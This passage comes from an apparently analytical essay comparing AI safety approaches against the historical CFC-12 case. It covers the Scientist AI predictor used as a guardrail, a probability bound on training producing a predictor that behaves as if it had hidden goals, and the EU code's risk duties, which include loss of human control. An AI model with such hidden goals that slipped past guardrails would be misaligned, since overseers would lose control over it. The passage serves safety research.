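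Their precautionary argument starts from the severity of the possible harm, which includes human extinction. Nobody knows how likely this is, but they cite surveys in which many machine learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligent AI above 10 per cent. They argue that when a risk is extremely severe and its likelihood is unknown, developers should look for a safer alternative that keeps most of the benefits.

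*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?* proposes an alternative called Scientist AI, a system that explains the world but does not act in it. One part generates theories to account for the data, and another answers questions by assigning probabilities. Researchers could use it to speed up their work, or as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the probability is too high.

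The situation with AI agents looks more like CFCs in 1975 than in 1930, because people have already named the harm and described how it might happen. But caution could also lead to deaths, as in Sunstein's arsenic example, by delaying medical research that agents might speed up. Much therefore depends on whether a non-agentic system can deliver similar benefits, and the case for that is still largely theoretical.

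A system without goals can also produce a dangerous design. In Wentworth's story about the fusion generator, GPT-N only answered a question. So the guardrail has to detect harm in a design that looks safe.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give part of a safety proof for such a system. They consider the chance that training accidentally produces a predictor that would cause a serious harm despite the guardrail:

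P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, before training favours some predictors over others. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. R is expected to be tiny because a predictor could bring about a difficult harm only through many wrong safety judgements that fit together. C is expected to be small because training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world.

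The theorem is about predictors that behave as if they had hidden goals, and it does not cover errors caused by too little data. It defines safety relative to what a perfect reasoner could infer from the available data. The 2026 paper leaves open whether those data reveal the relevant hazards.

An honest predictor trained on everything published by 1930 would have given a very low probability that CFC-12 would deplete the ozone layer. A user could have asked instead whether the gas would cause serious harm of any kind within a century, but few comparable gases had been in use long enough to inform the answer. Today the record includes CFCs and PFAS, so a well-calibrated predictor should give a higher probability of serious harm for a new long-lived fluorinated gas, even if no one has suggested how it might cause damage.

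### How the EU code joins a list with an open search

A regulator can combine a list with an open-ended duty, as the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) does in its chapter on safety and security. The code helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. This chapter covers only the most capable general-purpose models, which the act treats as a source of "systemic risk", so it does not apply to a specialised tool such as Refgen.

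Companies that sign the code must always assess four named risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large groups or powerful people

Companies must also search for risks that the code doesn't name. A company first lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples include major accidents and risks to the environment and to animals. The company must consider incidents, near misses and what it learns from monitoring models already in use. It then decides which risks are systemic and writes scenarios for each of those.

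In making that decision, the company considers features that many pathways to harm share. The code mentions risks that grow with a model's reach, develop faster than people can respond, set off other risks, or can be reversed only with extraordinary effort, if at all. These features resemble the properties that define hazard classes, but they have no numerical thresholds, and none of them triggers a restriction by itself.

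The code also endorses the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. Under it, companies should extrapolate from current rates of adoption. A similar duty might have helped in 1930. A search of the scientific literature would have found nothing against CFC-12, but in forecasting adoption, General Motors would have had to consider millions of machines instead of a few thousand. Someone might then have asked what a million tonnes of the gas would do in the air. No one could have answered at the time, but the question might have led someone to measure the gas before Lovelock did.

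The code took its present form on 10 July 2025 and is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* states that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate. Its basic structure was still in place in October 2026, when the Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explained how companies should divide responsibility for these risks. The underlying law is binding, and the Commission's AI Office began enforcing the law's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

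The AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that this is not enough, because companies still partly decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. They do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

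Giving companies discretion is a problem even for the named risks. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies' evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. The requirement to search for other risks is even harder to enforce, because the AI Office cannot easily tell whether a company that reports finding none searched thoroughly.

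### Comparing the methods

The last column gives the likely verdict on CFC-12 with the knowledge of 1930.

| Method | What people must know in advance | Useful designs lost | Unlisted harms that remain | CFC-12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on persistence | How long the substance and its breakdown products last | Harmless long-lived substances | Quick harms, such as diclofenac's to vultures | Rejected |
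| Impact measure | A model in which the effect appears | Designs that change a lot for the better | Effects missing from the model | Approved |
| Whitelist of substances | Which substances have a good record | Almost everything new | Harms from old substances, especially in new uses | Rejected |
| Quantilizer | A distribution with low average harm | Many top performers and anything truly new | Harms in the trusted distribution, up to 1/q times as large | Depends on the distribution |
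| Consensus sampling | That enough of the models are safe | Designs that only one model would propose | Harms that all the models overlook | Approved |
| Safety case | Which questions to ask | Safe designs with too little evidence | Harms that neither side raises | Approved |
| Safeguarded AI | A model of the world and a definition of catastrophe | Safe designs that nobody can prove safe | Pathways outside the model, and lesser harms | Approved |
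| Non-agentic predictor | Data from which the harm can be inferred | Work that needs an independent agent | Harms that the data give no sign of | Approved |
| EU code | Four named risks and a way to search for more | Models whose risks a company cannot make acceptable | Harms that the search misses | Probably approved |

A developer can combine several of these methods, but an impact measure, a safety case, a formal proof and a predictor are likely to miss the same harms if they all rely on the same scientific knowledge. A developer who already has a proof would therefore probably reduce the danger more by adding a limit on lifetime or an enforced cap on quantity than by adding a second proof based on the same model.
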